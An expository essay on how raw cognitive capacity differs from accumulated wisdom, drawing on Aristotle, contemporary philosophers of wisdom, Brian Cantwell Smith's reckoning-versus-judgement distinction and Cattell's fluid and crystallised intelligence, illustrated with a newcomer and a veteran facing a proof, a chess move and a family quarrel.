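# Raw Cognitive Capacity and Accumulated Wisdom in Accounts of Intelligence

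## What capacity, speed, knowledge, skill and wisdom mean here

Accounts of intelligence in philosophy, psychology and computer science often separate what a mind can do at a given moment from what it has become through experience. The first includes speed, memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and the second includes knowledge, skill, judgement and a sense of what matters. Aristotle drew one version of this distinction, between cleverness, which is skill at finding means to any end, and practical wisdom, which is deliberating well, with good ends, about how to live. Twentieth-century psychologists drew another, between "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve new problems that learned knowledge does not answer, and "crystallised intelligence", the knowledge and skill a person acquires through learning and culture. The two distinctions are different but easy to confuse.

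### A newcomer and a veteran

In this hypothetical example, a 24-year-old newcomer thinks quickly and can keep a lot in mind at once, but she has little experience. A 63-year-old veteran is slower at almost everything. He has played tournament chess for forty years and lived through several family quarrels, one of which he made worse. Each works alone on the same three problems.

One problem is to prove that any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Another is to choose a move in a chess position within ten minutes. The last is to advise a brother and sister who have fallen out over their dead mother's house. He wants to sell it now. She nursed their mother there for six years, unpaid, and wants to stay. They have stopped speaking, and both have asked for advice.

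The newcomer finishes the proof in four minutes. She picks any one of the six people and calls her Ann. Ann must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. The newcomer first supposes that Ann knows three of them. If any two of those three know each other, they and Ann are three mutual acquaintances. If no two of them do, the three are mutual strangers. The same argument covers the case where Ann knows none of the three, with "acquaintances" and "strangers" swapped. The veteran finishes in twenty-five minutes and twice loses track of which case he is in.

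Part of the difference is speed, which is how quickly a mind performs each elementary step of perceiving, comparing and inferring. Another part is working memory, the amount of information a mind can hold and manipulate at once. Here, that means remembering who knows whom while following a branch of the argument. A third part is general problem-solving, the ability to find a way forward when nothing learned supplies one. Nobody told the newcomer to begin by singling out one person, and the steps after that are routine. Together, these abilities make up cognitive capacity, which is what a mind can process at a given moment, whatever it has learned. A person can have one of these abilities without another, and could work through every step quickly but never think of singling out Ann.

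Knowledge is what a mind has learned and kept. If the veteran had seen the puzzle at school, he might have written out the proof in two minutes and finished before the newcomer, even though he works slowly. So a good result on a task is weak evidence of capacity until we know what the person had already learned.

The order reverses at the chessboard. The veteran sees within seconds where his knight belongs and spends the rest of the ten minutes checking. The newcomer, who learned the rules last year, works through many more variations and picks a worse move. The veteran has expertise, which is reliably superior performance in one domain, acquired by practice. A single brilliant game is not enough to show expertise. Expertise is also limited to its domain, so forty years of chess did not help the veteran with the proof. It takes more than knowledge, meaning facts one can recite, since a person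 can read many books on endgames and still lose them. Skill means being able to do something well, whether or not one does it better than most people.

Only the house is left to settle. Within an hour the newcomer has worked out a settlement that takes the market value, pays the sister for six years of care at the going wage, and splits the remainder. Her arithmetic is right. By evening the veteran has no figure, but he has asked the sister what their mother promised her, asked the brother whether he needs the money this year, and suggested that neither hire a lawyer before the spring.

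Most people would use the word "wise" here, but not for the proof. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) begin with a similar case, in which a mother whose children are arguing bitterly about money draws on her life experience to persuade them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. They argue that this seems wise and solving a tricky integral does not because textbook problems, unlike many problems in life, have correct answers and come with the information needed to find them. They list seven ways in which a problem can escape analysis, and at least three apply to the quarrel over the house. The money and the years of care have no common scale. Nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone put probabilities on them. The decision will also change the siblings themselves, who will want different things after going to court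 than after making peace.

Chess fits that list awkwardly. One of the seven items is a problem whose best answer would take more computation than anyone has. Most chess positions meet that description, yet few people would call a strong knight move wise, probably because the rules fix the goal and the players soon learn the result. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, make a similar point about firefighting. Good performance there means bringing the fire under control safely and efficiently, and researchers can work backward from that to the skills involved. They know of no such clear external criterion for wise persons or wise behaviour. Wisdom in the broad sense, then, is sound judgement about what matters and what to do in hard, open-ended situations.

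The example doesn't prove that the veteran has wisdom. The newcomer's settlement may end the quarrel, and the veteran may be refighting an old one of his own.

### Three meanings of "clever but not wise"

Suppose the brother reads the newcomer's settlement and says that she is clever but not wise. He might mean that she has not lived long enough to learn how such quarrels go, for example that people who argue about money are often arguing about something else, or that a settlement one side resents tends not to last. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a long list of what a wise person knows, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) quotes in full. The list includes which dangers threaten one's goals, which limitations are unavoidable, when to take the long view, and what one's own real motives are.

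Wisdom in this sense is a kind of knowledge, defined by its subject, and it differs from capacity as the contents of a library differ from the speed of the reader. The subject is hard to define precisely. Knowing how to open a blocked airway in an emergency matters enormously to somebody's well-being, but according to the encyclopedia's entry, it is odd to say that this knowledge makes a person wiser. Still, a newcomer who lacks only wisdom in this sense is not to blame, and she can gain it by living longer or, perhaps, by being told.

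The brother might instead mean that she mistook the kind of problem she had. She treated a quarrel like a calculation, felt sure of the answer, and never asked what she did not know. This is a complaint about how she judges under uncertainty, and more facts about families might not help. In that case, she lacks metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, which includes knowing what one does not know. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. The cardiologist is wise because she recognizes the limits of her own expertise.

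Capacity is how powerfully a person can reason, while wisdom includes directing that reasoning well. A strong reasoner who starts from a false picture of the situation will get further in the wrong direction than a weak one. Glück and Weststrate report that people reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it as somebody else's than when they imagine it as their own. This change of perspective adds no knowledge and presumably leaves raw ability unchanged, so something else must account for the better reasoning. The researchers scored what people said about imagined problems, which may not match what they would do. Wisdom still depends partly on capacity, because watching one's own thinking takes up working memory. Glück and Weststrate suggest that a person probably needs a certain amount of intelligence to act wisely, and that beyond this threshold more intelligence is unlikely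 to bring more wisdom.

Humility alone is not enough for wisdom either. In Plato's account, the oracle at Delphi declared that no one was wiser than Socrates, and Socrates concluded that this was because he did not claim knowledge he lacked. Some readers have built a theory of wisdom on this story. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who firmly believe they are not wise are correct. Good judgement under uncertainty also requires responding sensibly to one's ignorance, as the cardiologist did when she picked the right colleague to ask.

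The brother could also mean that the newcomer has the wrong ends. Suppose she has a friend who wants to buy the house cheaply, and she has designed the settlement to force a quick sale. Her knowledge of both siblings and her judgement of the odds are excellent, and she has allowed for everything that might go wrong, but most people would still refuse to call her wise. The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic case in his *Methods of Ethics*, where he observed that people readily call the most accomplished swindler clever but never wise. The swindler lacks the right ends. Capacity can serve any end, so more of it would make him more dangerous without improving his ends, and years of practice might do the same.

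Philosophers disagree about whether wisdom requires the right ends. Aristotle thought it impossible to be practically wise without being good, but the contemporary philosopher Dennis Whitcomb holds that even a deeply evil person could be wise. Whitcomb also describes a deeply depressed man who knows how to live well and gives excellent advice, but has no wish to live well himself. He would take the man's advice and call him wise. Most psychologists side with Aristotle to the extent that they include motives in their models of wisdom. Glück and Weststrate, for example, count concern for others, along with life knowledge and metacognition, among the things a person needs to act wisely in real life. *The Intelligent Attitude*, a paper on what intelligence tests leave out, says that most models of wisdom, unlike the dominant models of intelligence, include attitudes as well as abilities.

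Knowing little about life, judging badly when unsure and wanting bad things are different failings, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others. Evidence that old people know more about life does not show that they judge better when they are unsure, and a person who is well aware of how little she knows may still want terrible things.

### Experience, age and mere exposure

The veteran may have learned to handle the quarrel through experience, meaning encounters with situations and their outcomes from which an agent can learn. His sixty-three years are only a rough proxy for it. In *Experience and Thinking*, a chapter of his book on education, the American philosopher John Dewey argues that experience has an active side, trying something, and a passive side, undergoing what follows, and that its value depends on the connection between them. Activity alone does not count, so a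 man who has played ten thousand fast games of chess and never looked back at a loss has not had much experience in Dewey's sense.

The connection depends on feedback, which is information about how a judgement or action turned out. A chess player gets it within hours and can replay the game to find the mistake. The veteran may wait ten years to learn whether the siblings are still speaking, and he will never learn what would have happened had they taken the newcomer's advice. This is a problem for the view that wisdom is a skill like any other. The philosopher Matt Stichter, who defends a version of that view, has discussed the worry that people need feedback to develop a skill but have difficulty finding out whether they are getting things right morally.

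People may learn nothing even from a vivid outcome. In *More on the MORE Life Experience Model*, Glück, Bluck and Weststrate (2018) observe that nearly everyone meets hardship but few people become wise. They write that virtually all researchers agree that wisdom comes from reflecting on experiences, not merely from having them. How people reflect seems to matter too. In interviews about difficult events, some people examined what the event could teach them about themselves and about life. Others came to see the event as good and stopped thinking about it, like the cancer survivor who was glad in retrospect to have had the disease. The first way of reflecting was associated with higher wisdom scores and the second with greater well-being. These are correlations, and people who are already wise may just be more likely to reflect in the first way.

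Research has not established that wisdom rises steadily with age. Glück and Weststrate cite studies in which wisdom rises with age, falls, peaks in midlife, dips in midlife, or shows no relation to age. *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving*, a paper on ageing and wisdom, describes a study in which scores on most of the five components measured declined after sixty. Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different parts of wisdom. The studies that Glück and Weststrate cite also compared people of different ages at one time, so they cannot separate the effect of growing older from the effect of having been born earlier. They undermine the assumption that age guarantees wisdom, but they do not show that experience is useless.

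People also differ in learning efficiency, which is how much skill an agent gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. If the newcomer needs two family quarrels to learn what the veteran learned from six, she learns more efficiently, although he may still know more.

### When one mind out-thinks another, and whether wisdom can be hurried

One agent out-thinks another when it reaches better answers or decisions on a specified task, with specified time and information. Without those conditions, the term has no definite meaning. The newcomer out-thinks the veteran on the proof. He also out-thinks her at chess when both have ten minutes, but he might not if she had a week and he still had ten minutes.

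The house is harder to score. The veteran had better information because he asked for it, and knowing what to ask was much of what he did well. Giving both of them the same facts would make the comparison fairer, but it would no longer test whether they knew what to ask. There is also no agreed standard for judging the answer. Among the open questions Johnson and colleagues list at the end of their paper is whether the wisdom of AI systems might exceed that of humans and, if so, how humans would know. The same difficulty arises between two people. An adviser who sees further than his listeners can be hard for them to tell from a foolish one, because both will sometimes recommend things that look foolish to them.

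Whether a newcomer can become wise quickly depends first on what she lacks. If she lacks the veteran's store of lessons, she might learn in a month of reading or instruction what the veteran took decades to collect, provided that such lessons can be taught. If she lacks judgement under uncertainty, she probably needs practice on cases whose outcomes she can see. A quicker mind would help her think through each case faster, but she would still have to wait as long for the outcome. If she lacks good aims, as a swindler does, it is not clear that more time would help.

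## Cleverness and practical wisdom in philosophy

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness (*deinotes*) as the ability to achieve one's aims. He thinks swindlers and wise people share it, and he praises it when the aim is noble but dismisses it as "mere smartness" when the aim is bad. A practically wise person needs cleverness because good aims achieve little without the means to reach them.

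### Why cleverness is not enough

Aristotle thinks wisdom requires more than cleverness because of how practical reasoning begins. A person deciding what to do starts from a premise about what is best, adds premises about the situation, and ends with an action. In the quarrel over the house, the newcomer might start from the thought that a fair division matters most, observe that six years of unpaid nursing deserve payment, and arrive at her settlement. Cleverness covers everything after the first premise. But Aristotle says that premise is evident only to a good person, because wickedness leaves people mistaken about what is best. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

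Vice damages judgment selectively. Pleasure and pain spoil a man's beliefs about what he ought to do, but not his belief that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. An heir who badly wants the money can still add up the estate correctly while losing sight of why his sister's years of nursing should count. Aristotle accepts that a bad man who calculates cleverly has, in one sense, deliberated correctly, because he gets what he set out to get, though what he gets is a great evil.

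Good impulses are not enough either. According to Aristotle, children and even animals can be brave or just by nature, but without reason these qualities do harm, just as a strong body moving without sight stumbles badly. He calls these qualities natural virtue, and he thinks it is related to full virtue roughly as cleverness is to practical wisdom.

The weak step is from "bad people choose badly" to "only good people can see what is best", because a person might know quite well what is best and not want it. In the same chapter, Aristotle asks why anyone should acquire practical wisdom when he could obey someone who has it, as patients obey doctors without studying medicine. Part of his answer is that a good person must choose good acts for their own sake, not merely perform them. This explains why obedience makes nobody good, but not why a bad person could not know correct advice about how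 to live and pass it on. Dennis Whitcomb, who holds that an evil person could be wise, can therefore accept most of what Aristotle says about cleverness and still reject the conclusion.

### Thales and the young geometer

A person can reason very well and still lack practical wisdom if he applies his reasoning only to other subjects. Aristotle's examples are Thales and Anaxagoras, early Greek philosophers who studied the heavens and the makeup of the world. People saw that they were ignorant of their own advantage, and said that they knew things "remarkable, admirable, difficult, and divine, but useless". Aristotle grants them theoretical wisdom, which combines a grasp of first principles with the ability to prove what follows from them, but he says they lack practical wisdom because they do not seek human goods.

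Aristotle distinguishes theoretical from practical wisdom by their subject matter. Theoretical wisdom deals with what cannot be otherwise, and people don't deliberate about what they cannot change. The good also differs from one kind of creature to another, as what is healthy differs for people and fish, while what is straight is the same for both. A person could therefore know all of geometry without knowing what to do about a quarrel.

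Acting well also takes knowledge of particulars. A man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will make nobody healthy. Someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. Aristotle finds support for this in the fact that young men become good geometers and mathematicians, while people do not think that a young man of practical wisdom can be found. His explanation amounts to a short argument:

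1. Practical wisdom requires knowing particulars as well as general truths.
2. People become familiar with particulars through experience.
3. Experience takes a long time to acquire.
4. So the young cannot be practically wise.

The argument does not apply to mathematics, because its objects "exist by abstraction" and a boy can grasp what a triangle is without having seen much of the world. But Aristotle adds that a boy cannot become a philosopher or a physicist either, because the first principles of those subjects, though theoretical, come from experience, and the young repeat the right words without conviction. On this view, Thales also needed experience, although of a different kind than practical wisdom requires.

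The argument rests on an observation with little support, since Aristotle reports only what people in his day thought. Modern studies find no steady rise in wisdom with age, but they do not settle whether any teenager has ever been wise.

### Years or varied cases

"Particulars" can mean two things in this argument. Some are facts about a kind of thing, such as that chicken is a light meat, which a cookbook could supply. Others are facts about the situation at hand. Aristotle mentions a man who knows that heavy water is bad but fails to notice that the water in front of him is heavy, which no book could tell him. Aristotle compares noticing this to perception, like seeing that the figure before us is a triangle. Experience is hard to replace only for this second kind of fact. Even then, it can't supply the fact itself, because nobody has met the present situation before, so earlier cases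 must have trained an ability to recognise what matters in new ones.

Some philosophers might deny that wisdom involves particulars at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of contemporary theories considers restricting it to a general understanding of how to live, but notes that a wise person could then give only limited advice. That restriction seems too severe, because if the veteran helped the brother and sister, he did so by asking about their mother's promise and this year's money.

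Whether people can learn such things only through experience depends partly on whether anyone can write them down. If a philosopher could state rules that told anybody what to do in any situation, a clever teenager could learn them and act as well as a sage. Julia Annas, who defends a view of virtue rooted in Greek philosophy, calls this the "computer manual model" of ethics. She rejects it partly because of what it implies about the teenager and partly because a vicious adviser could use the manual just as well. The philosophers Jason Swartwood and Valerie Tiberius add in *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom* that each set of rules so far has, in some cases, given guidance that people reject when they think clearly.

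Annas's example assumes that no teenager could be wise, so using it to support Aristotle's argument is circular. The record of failed rules is better evidence, though it does not prove that every future attempt must fail. Even if no such rules exist, a person can learn from cases she has not lived through. Swartwood and Tiberius describe how people refine their judgement by analogy, for example by asking whether texting while driving differs in any relevant way from driving drunk. A nineteen-year-old can do this by thinking carefully about cases that have been described to her.

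Experience takes most people a long time to gain, but only because they meet cases slowly. Suppose sound judgement about family quarrels required seeing forty varied ones (nobody knows the real figure). Someone who sees two a year would need twenty years. A family mediator who sees four a week would need ten weeks, although she would have to wait longer to learn whether the settlements held.

Years might still matter in their own right. Some experiences, such as a long marriage, take decades. Aristotle also remarks that a particular age seems to bring judgement with it, which implies that "nature is the cause". If so, the young may lack practical wisdom partly because their minds are still maturing, however much they have seen. Ferkany (2023), who rejects Aristotle's equation of practical intelligence with full virtue, suggests that wisdom takes time both because thought, feeling and motivation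 have to develop and because people ordinarily need time to pass from beginner to expert. We cannot work out how much each contributes from the shortage of wise teenagers. Aristotle's argument supports the need for many varied encounters fairly well, but gives much weaker support for requiring a fixed number of years.

### Good intentions without experience

In *Practical Wisdom* (2006), the virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse argues that scholars have missed the importance of experience because they usually compare the practically wise person with someone wicked or weak-willed. Such people differ from the wise in their aims or self-control, so the comparison shows little about what experience does. She suggests comparing the wise with people who have natural virtue and so already mean well.

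The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), which Hursthouse wrote with Glen Pettigrove, develops the comparison through what they call "nice adolescents". These young people often harm those they mean to help. They may think it kind to hide a painful truth from a friend who needs to know it. They are bad at foreseeing how an action will affect people. They also misjudge what matters, treating personal disadvantage as a serious rival to honesty or justice. A practically wise adult, by contrast, sees which features of a situation matter most, or that only one of them matters at all. Hursthouse adds that wise people read others well, and can tell when someone with a smiling front is hurt or when an awkward thank-you is genuine.

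Her case is most convincing for foresight and for reading people, because both plausibly improve as one observes more people. It is less clear that experience corrects the wrong weighting. An adolescent who gives her own convenience as much weight as honesty may need a better upbringing more than she needs more experience, and many experienced adults weigh things the same way.

Hursthouse grants that much of what experience teaches is plain worldly knowledge, and that the wise share a threshold amount of it with some of the wicked. A swindler, for example, has to read people well. But she maintains that the wise have a superior version of this knowledge. A critic could ask what the superior version contains besides caring about the right things. If it contains nothing else, then experience supplies one ingredient of practical wisdom, good character supplies another, and a person can have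 either alone. Nothing in the comparison ties worldly knowledge to age. A girl of fifteen who has nursed a parent and run a household might have more of it than a sheltered man of fifty.

### Wisdom as knowledge of how to live

Many contemporary philosophers begin by asking what a wise person knows. Robert Nozick defines wisdom as what people need to understand to live well and to cope with the central problems and dangers of human life. His list of these things is in effect a list of what intelligence does not include. Most people learn them by living, but because Nozick defines wisdom by what a person understands, someone who somehow learned all of them from books would also be wise.

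In *Wisdom*, an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sharon Ryan raises a problem for any theory of this kind. A person could know all about living well and still behave so recklessly that nobody would call him wise. The usual remedy is to require that wise people live by what they know, and Ryan counts Nozick among those who would accept this requirement. John Kekes would accept it too. He describes the wise person as knowing how to construct a pattern that is likely to lead to a good life, given the human situation. Kekes adds good judgement to intelligence. Such judgement applies knowledge to action, and he thinks that wisdom ought to "show in the man who has it". The encyclopedia's summary of his view includes no minimum requirement for experience.

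Whitcomb's depressed man, who gives excellent advice but has no wish to live well, is a counterexample to that remedy. Defenders reply that knowing how to live well and refusing to try is deeply irrational, and that a wise person with depression would at least seek help. They can also cite traditions that treat control of one's own mind as a mark of wisdom, such as the Bhagavad Gita's praise of the sage whom misfortune does not agitate. This reply works for someone who could try but won't, though less well for a man whose illness has taken away his capacity to want things. A milder requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sharon Ryan and to Shane Ryan, is that wise people be committed or disposed to live well, whether or not they succeed. People who fail only through bad luck can then still count as wise, but Whitcomb's man cannot.

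In *Wisdom*, Grimm (2014) divides knowing how to live well into three parts: knowing what is good or important for well-being, knowing where one stands in relation to it, and knowing a strategy for obtaining it. He illustrates the second part with a husband who knows that a loving marriage matters but mistakenly thinks he has one, even as his selfishness erodes it. The husband seems foolish even though he has the right values.

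Grimm thinks experience matters because it teaches people what different possibilities are like, and therefore how much weight to give them. Someone who dreads losing his job may lose it, struggle through, and discover that his friendships and health were worth more. A parent who thinks a long drive with three children won't be that bad soon learns otherwise. But experience is not enough, because people can draw the wrong lesson from it, like the man who concludes from a painful break-up that he should never trust anyone again. Grimm's definition requires the knowledge but doesn't specify how a person must get it. He describes the elderly, wise or not, as a source of evidence about what various choices are like, so listening to them could replace some firsthand experience.

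Sharon Ryan thinks that wisdom requires justified beliefs but not knowledge, because knowledge requires truth. Socrates, Confucius and Hypatia had good reasons for many beliefs that later turned out to be false, and it seems harsh to deny that they were wise on that account. In *Wisdom Beyond Rationality*, Fileva and Tresan (2012) answer with the case of a man who reads a seemingly decisive argument for killing innocent people, including his own children, whenever their organs would save more lives. The argument contains a fallacy too subtle for him to notice, and everyone he has reason to trust on moral questions accepts it. His belief is justified, but acting on it would not be wise. Fileva and Tresan accept that wisdom then depends partly on luck, as intelligence does. They also agree with Ryan that false beliefs about physics or geography need not disqualify anyone. Their position is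 more plausible than Ryan's because errors about when to kill, unlike errors about physics, necessarily impair a person's judgement about how to live.

Shane Ryan holds that wisdom requires understanding. A person who had memorised a sage's opinions might know them on the sage's word, but could not adapt them to a new case or explain them to someone in trouble. Understanding adds to intelligence a grasp of how the considerations fit together. A person cannot become wise merely by being told things, but might by thinking hard about other people's lives, so the theory does not obviously require much personal experience. Some epistemologists think that understanding is only a form of knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even if they are right, it would have to be knowledge of many connections, which the memoriser would still lack.

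### Breadth, rationality and one's own values

Whitcomb holds that the wise know academic subjects as well as how to live. He asks us to imagine two people who know equally much about living well, one of whom knows more about some valuable academic subject, and he expects us to call that person wiser. On his account, wisdom adds deep knowledge to intelligence and requires neither good motives nor any particular amount of experience. Shane Ryan disagrees, saying that knowing a little more chemistry makes nobody wiser and that there may have been wise people in the distant past who knew almost none. Whitcomb could use Grimm's distinction between being wise in some field and being wise overall to reply that the better chemist may be wiser as a chemist, but he would then give up the claim that she is wiser as a person.

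Sharon Ryan's own view, the Deep Rationality Theory, is more demanding. On this theory, a wise person has a wide variety of justified beliefs, both about academic subjects and about how to live rationally. She has very few unjustified beliefs, is sensitive to her limitations, and is deeply committed to living rationally and acquiring better beliefs. Ryan added the commitment to further learning after her student Matthew Robinson pointed out that her earlier theory lacked it. Experience matters only indirectly, because a rational plan for living includes learning from one's mistakes. A well-read and careful 24-year-old might come close to meeting every condition.

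Fileva and Tresan argue that someone could meet all of Ryan's conditions and still not know what to do. A colonel has orders to send his troops up a hill. He justifiably believes that obeying would be immoral and that disobeying would bring prison for him and disgrace for his family. He has the beliefs and commitments that the theory requires, but they conflict. Ryan had anticipated this objection, replying that a wise person will have justified beliefs about what is more important and a commitment to doing what is best. Fileva and Tresan find this unhelpful because if "best" refers to a further kind of rationality, Ryan needs to explain it, and if it just means what a wise person would choose, the definition is circular.

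Fileva and Tresan think the missing element is a capacity to judge, and illustrate it with a story about the psychiatrist Leslie Farber. A professor gave a lifeless talk about the good at a discussion group Farber hosted. Farber listened politely for twenty minutes, then cleared his throat, waved a hand, and broke in to ask what the professor himself thought. He is unlikely to have held a justified belief about how many times to clear his throat before interrupting. Fileva and Tresan compare wisdom with musical ability, which nobody would describe as a set of beliefs about which sounds to make in what order. Whether Farber acted wisely is open to dispute, but the comparison does not depend on it.

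Tiberius starts from a person's own values. In her account, wise people know what matters to them, bring their emotions into line with it, and can shift their attention between values as the occasion requires. They live lives they could sincerely endorse on reflection. These habits add self-awareness and flexibility to intelligence. Experience has a continuing role in the theory because a wise person's conception of a good life must be flexible enough for her to learn from what happens, although Tiberius does not specify a minimum amount of experience.

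One worry about Tiberius's account is that nobody consults a master plan before answering a sexist joke, and that wisdom so described would belong mainly to intellectuals. Swartwood and Tiberius explain that the conception of a good life is a rough map of values that guides attention, so wise people need not deduce their actions from it. A harder problem is that a contented swindler might reflect honestly and endorse his life. Tiberius can answer that she is describing what it takes to live a good life from one's own point of view, which is narrower than Aristotle's practical wisdom. That answer is fair, but the swindler still counts as wise in her sense.

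### Wisdom as a skill

Farber's timing looks more like skill than belief. But Aristotle denied that practical wisdom is an art, by which he meant a skill of making things. A sculptor who spoils a statue on purpose is a better sculptor than one who spoils it by accident, whereas a man who wrongs his brother on purpose is further from practical wisdom than one who does it by mistake. Aristotle adds that making has an end beyond itself, such as the statue, while good action is its own end.

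Swartwood defends a modern version of the comparison between wisdom and skill. He says that wisdom is the same kind of understanding that experts use to make decisions in firefighting, teaching or military tactics. In these fields, as in life generally, many factors interact and people have to manage their feelings to carry out a decision. Swartwood and Tiberius list five abilities that such experts have. They often see at once what a situation requires, can reason slowly when they don't, and know which of the two to trust. They also regulate their emotions and surroundings so that they act on their decisions, and arrange their practice so that they improve. All five abilities go beyond cognitive capacity, and people develop them through practice. Experience is therefore close to being part of the theory, and it is measured by practice with feedback, however many years that takes.

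Swartwood and Tiberius partly answer the problem Matt Stichter raised with feedback about how to live. A firefighter can see whether the roof caved in. Someone who has advised a family can likewise see whether its members are speaking again, but she must also decide whether that was the outcome that mattered. Swartwood and Tiberius say she has to do this by reflecting on her values and on similar cases. Reflection can expose inconsistency, but it is less likely to correct someone whose values are consistent and bad. The comparison with firefighting is therefore weakest for such people, as Aristotle would expect.

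The modern version of his objection concerns motivation. A pianist who refuses to play again keeps her skill, and so does a firefighter who prefers to let a building burn. But someone who sees what kindness requires and has no desire to do it is to that extent unwise. Defenders of the skill model can add a motive to their definition of wisdom and keep the rest of the comparison. They can also argue that expert decisions already depend on trained feelings that move people to act, but this is less convincing because the firefighter has the skill and no desire to use it.

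Stichter accepts only part of the view that wisdom is a skill. He treats the virtues as skills and thinks that ordinary expertise already includes much of what philosophers credit to practical wisdom. Unlike an expert, however, a wise person must ask whether the goal of a practice is worth pursuing and how it fits into a good life. Stichter therefore thinks wisdom also involves broad knowledge of what is good and bad for people, which neither intelligence nor expertise provides. This knowledge develops through experience but is not a skill. Swartwood and Tiberius reply that some experts do examine their goals. A good teacher, for example, may have to ask whether grading is worth doing at all. They are right that some skills include reflection on goals, but questioning the value of grading is still far from asking what a whole life is for.

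Cheng-hung Tsai defines practical wisdom as skill in living well, which makes the goal part of the definition. He also requires a wise person to know what well-being involves, know the best means to it, and succeed in living by that knowledge. He ties well-being to the overall success of a person's attitudes, including desires and aims. People presumably acquire this skill through practice, as they do other skills. Tsai acknowledges a gap between skill and wisdom, since a skilled person may be unable to explain herself or advise others, and the knowledge requirements address it. With these additions, however, his theory looks much like Grimm's, with a requirement of success that a person could fail to meet through bad luck.

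Defenders of the comparison also disagree about how much a skilled person can put into words. Annas thinks that learners begin by practising under experts and later grasp the principles behind good performance. Stichter models skill on driving, which people learn mainly by doing and experts do by intuition. Hasselberger's *Knowing More than We Can Tell* criticises both Annas's intellectual picture and the anti-intellectual one of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and draws on Wittgenstein for an account of perceptive judgement that comes before reflection. All of them expect virtue to grow out of experience, but if Annas is right, a good teacher could shorten the process by stating the principles. This would help less if the skill lies mostly in intuition, and the learner would need more cases.

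### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, drew a related distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for calculation in a broad sense, including the pattern-finding of machine learning, and "judgement" for deliberation that is accountable to the world itself and rests on ethical commitment. A person who judges knows that her picture of a situation may be wrong, cares whether it is, and takes responsibility for what she does. The philosopher John Haugeland had complained that computers don't give a damn, and Smith took the emphasis on caring from him.

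Reckoning resembles cleverness in that more of it does not bring good ends, but the two differ. A swindler lacks the ethical commitment, but he has a stake in the world. He cares a great deal whether his picture of the victim is accurate, and he knows the difference between real money and a forged cheque. Smith thought that the computers of his time had no such stake. Smith also differs from Aristotle in what he finds missing. He thought that processing more cases would not turn reckoning into judgement if nothing was at stake for the system.

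Some of Smith's claims about machines now look mistaken. He described machine learning as shallow inference over huge numbers of weakly related variables, and contrasted it with the many-step reasoning of older symbolic programs. Large language models, also built by machine learning, now write out long chains of reasoning, prove theorems and discuss everyday predicaments that no programmer described in advance. Smith also doubted that the learning methods of 2019, or their proposed successors, would lead to genuine intelligence. If genuine intelligence means broad competence at unfamiliar problems, later systems cast serious doubt on his view.

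If judgement means caring whether one is right, the performance of language models does not settle whether they have it. A language model can produce the veteran's question about what the mother promised and revise its advice when given the answer. Smith could say that this is still reckoning, but he would then need some way other than the quality of the advice to tell judgement from its imitation. Whitcomb sees no need for such a test in the case of his depressed man, but that man lacks only a desire to live well.

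## Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists reached their own version of the distinction by studying test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain this. The pattern has held up well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one common dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests.

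In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into two kinds, fluid and crystallised. Most testing had concentrated on children and young adults, but he and his former student John Horn wanted to know how intelligence changes with age. Some abilities lasted while others faded, which is hard to explain if there is only one kind of general intelligence.

### Cattell's two abilities

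A typical test item for fluid intelligence is a grid of nine squares with the last one empty. The squares in the top row contain five, two and three dots, and those in the middle row contain six, two and four. The bottom row begins with seven and three. The test-taker has to work out that the third number in each row is the first minus the second, and so draw four dots. Solving it takes almost no knowledge beyond counting.

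A typical item for crystallised intelligence asks what "frugal" means. Somebody who has never met the word gains little by thinking harder about it.

Horn showed that people can also solve a single problem with either fluid or crystallised intelligence, so the answer alone doesn't show which they used. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe each, and half of the others are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A pupil who has learned algebra can call the number of one-legged patients *x* and write *x* + ½(100 − *x*) × 2, which comes to 100 whatever *x* is. A younger child might notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, because half wear two and half wear none, and so reach 100 without algebra.

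Horn described fluid intelligence as formless, able to "flow into" many activities, and crystallised intelligence as a "precipitate out of experience". The second phrase summarises a theory of where knowledge comes from.

### The investment theory

Cattell thought that people acquire crystallised intelligence by investing fluid intelligence in learning. A child learning long division needs fluid intelligence to work out how the steps fit together. Once she has learned the procedure, she can use it without working it out again. Children who reason better learn more from each lesson, so they build up more knowledge over the years.

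Cattell counted time, interest and memory as part of the investment, along with fluid ability, and thought that learning depends on opportunity, as Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) explain in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*. Later researchers asked whether interest adds to the effect of fluid ability or multiplies it. If interest multiplies the effect, a bright child bored by school would waste most of her advantage.

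The theory explains why people who score well on one ability tend to score well on the other. But this correlation is weak evidence for it, because good schools might improve both, or each ability might help the other to grow. A better test follows the same people over time and estimates an equation like this one, where Gf stands for fluid intelligence and Gc for crystallised intelligence:

change in Gc = *a* + *b* × (starting Gc) + *c* × (starting Gf)

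The investment theory predicts that *c* is positive, meaning that if two pupils know the same amount today, the one who reasons better should know more next year.

Scherrer and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies that followed children, adolescents or young adults for between six months and six years. Most of the studies that tested whether people with higher fluid ability gain more knowledge found that they did, but one found that pupils with higher fluid ability gained less. Seven of the eight studies took place in Germany, and some measured knowledge with ability tests while others used school achievement.

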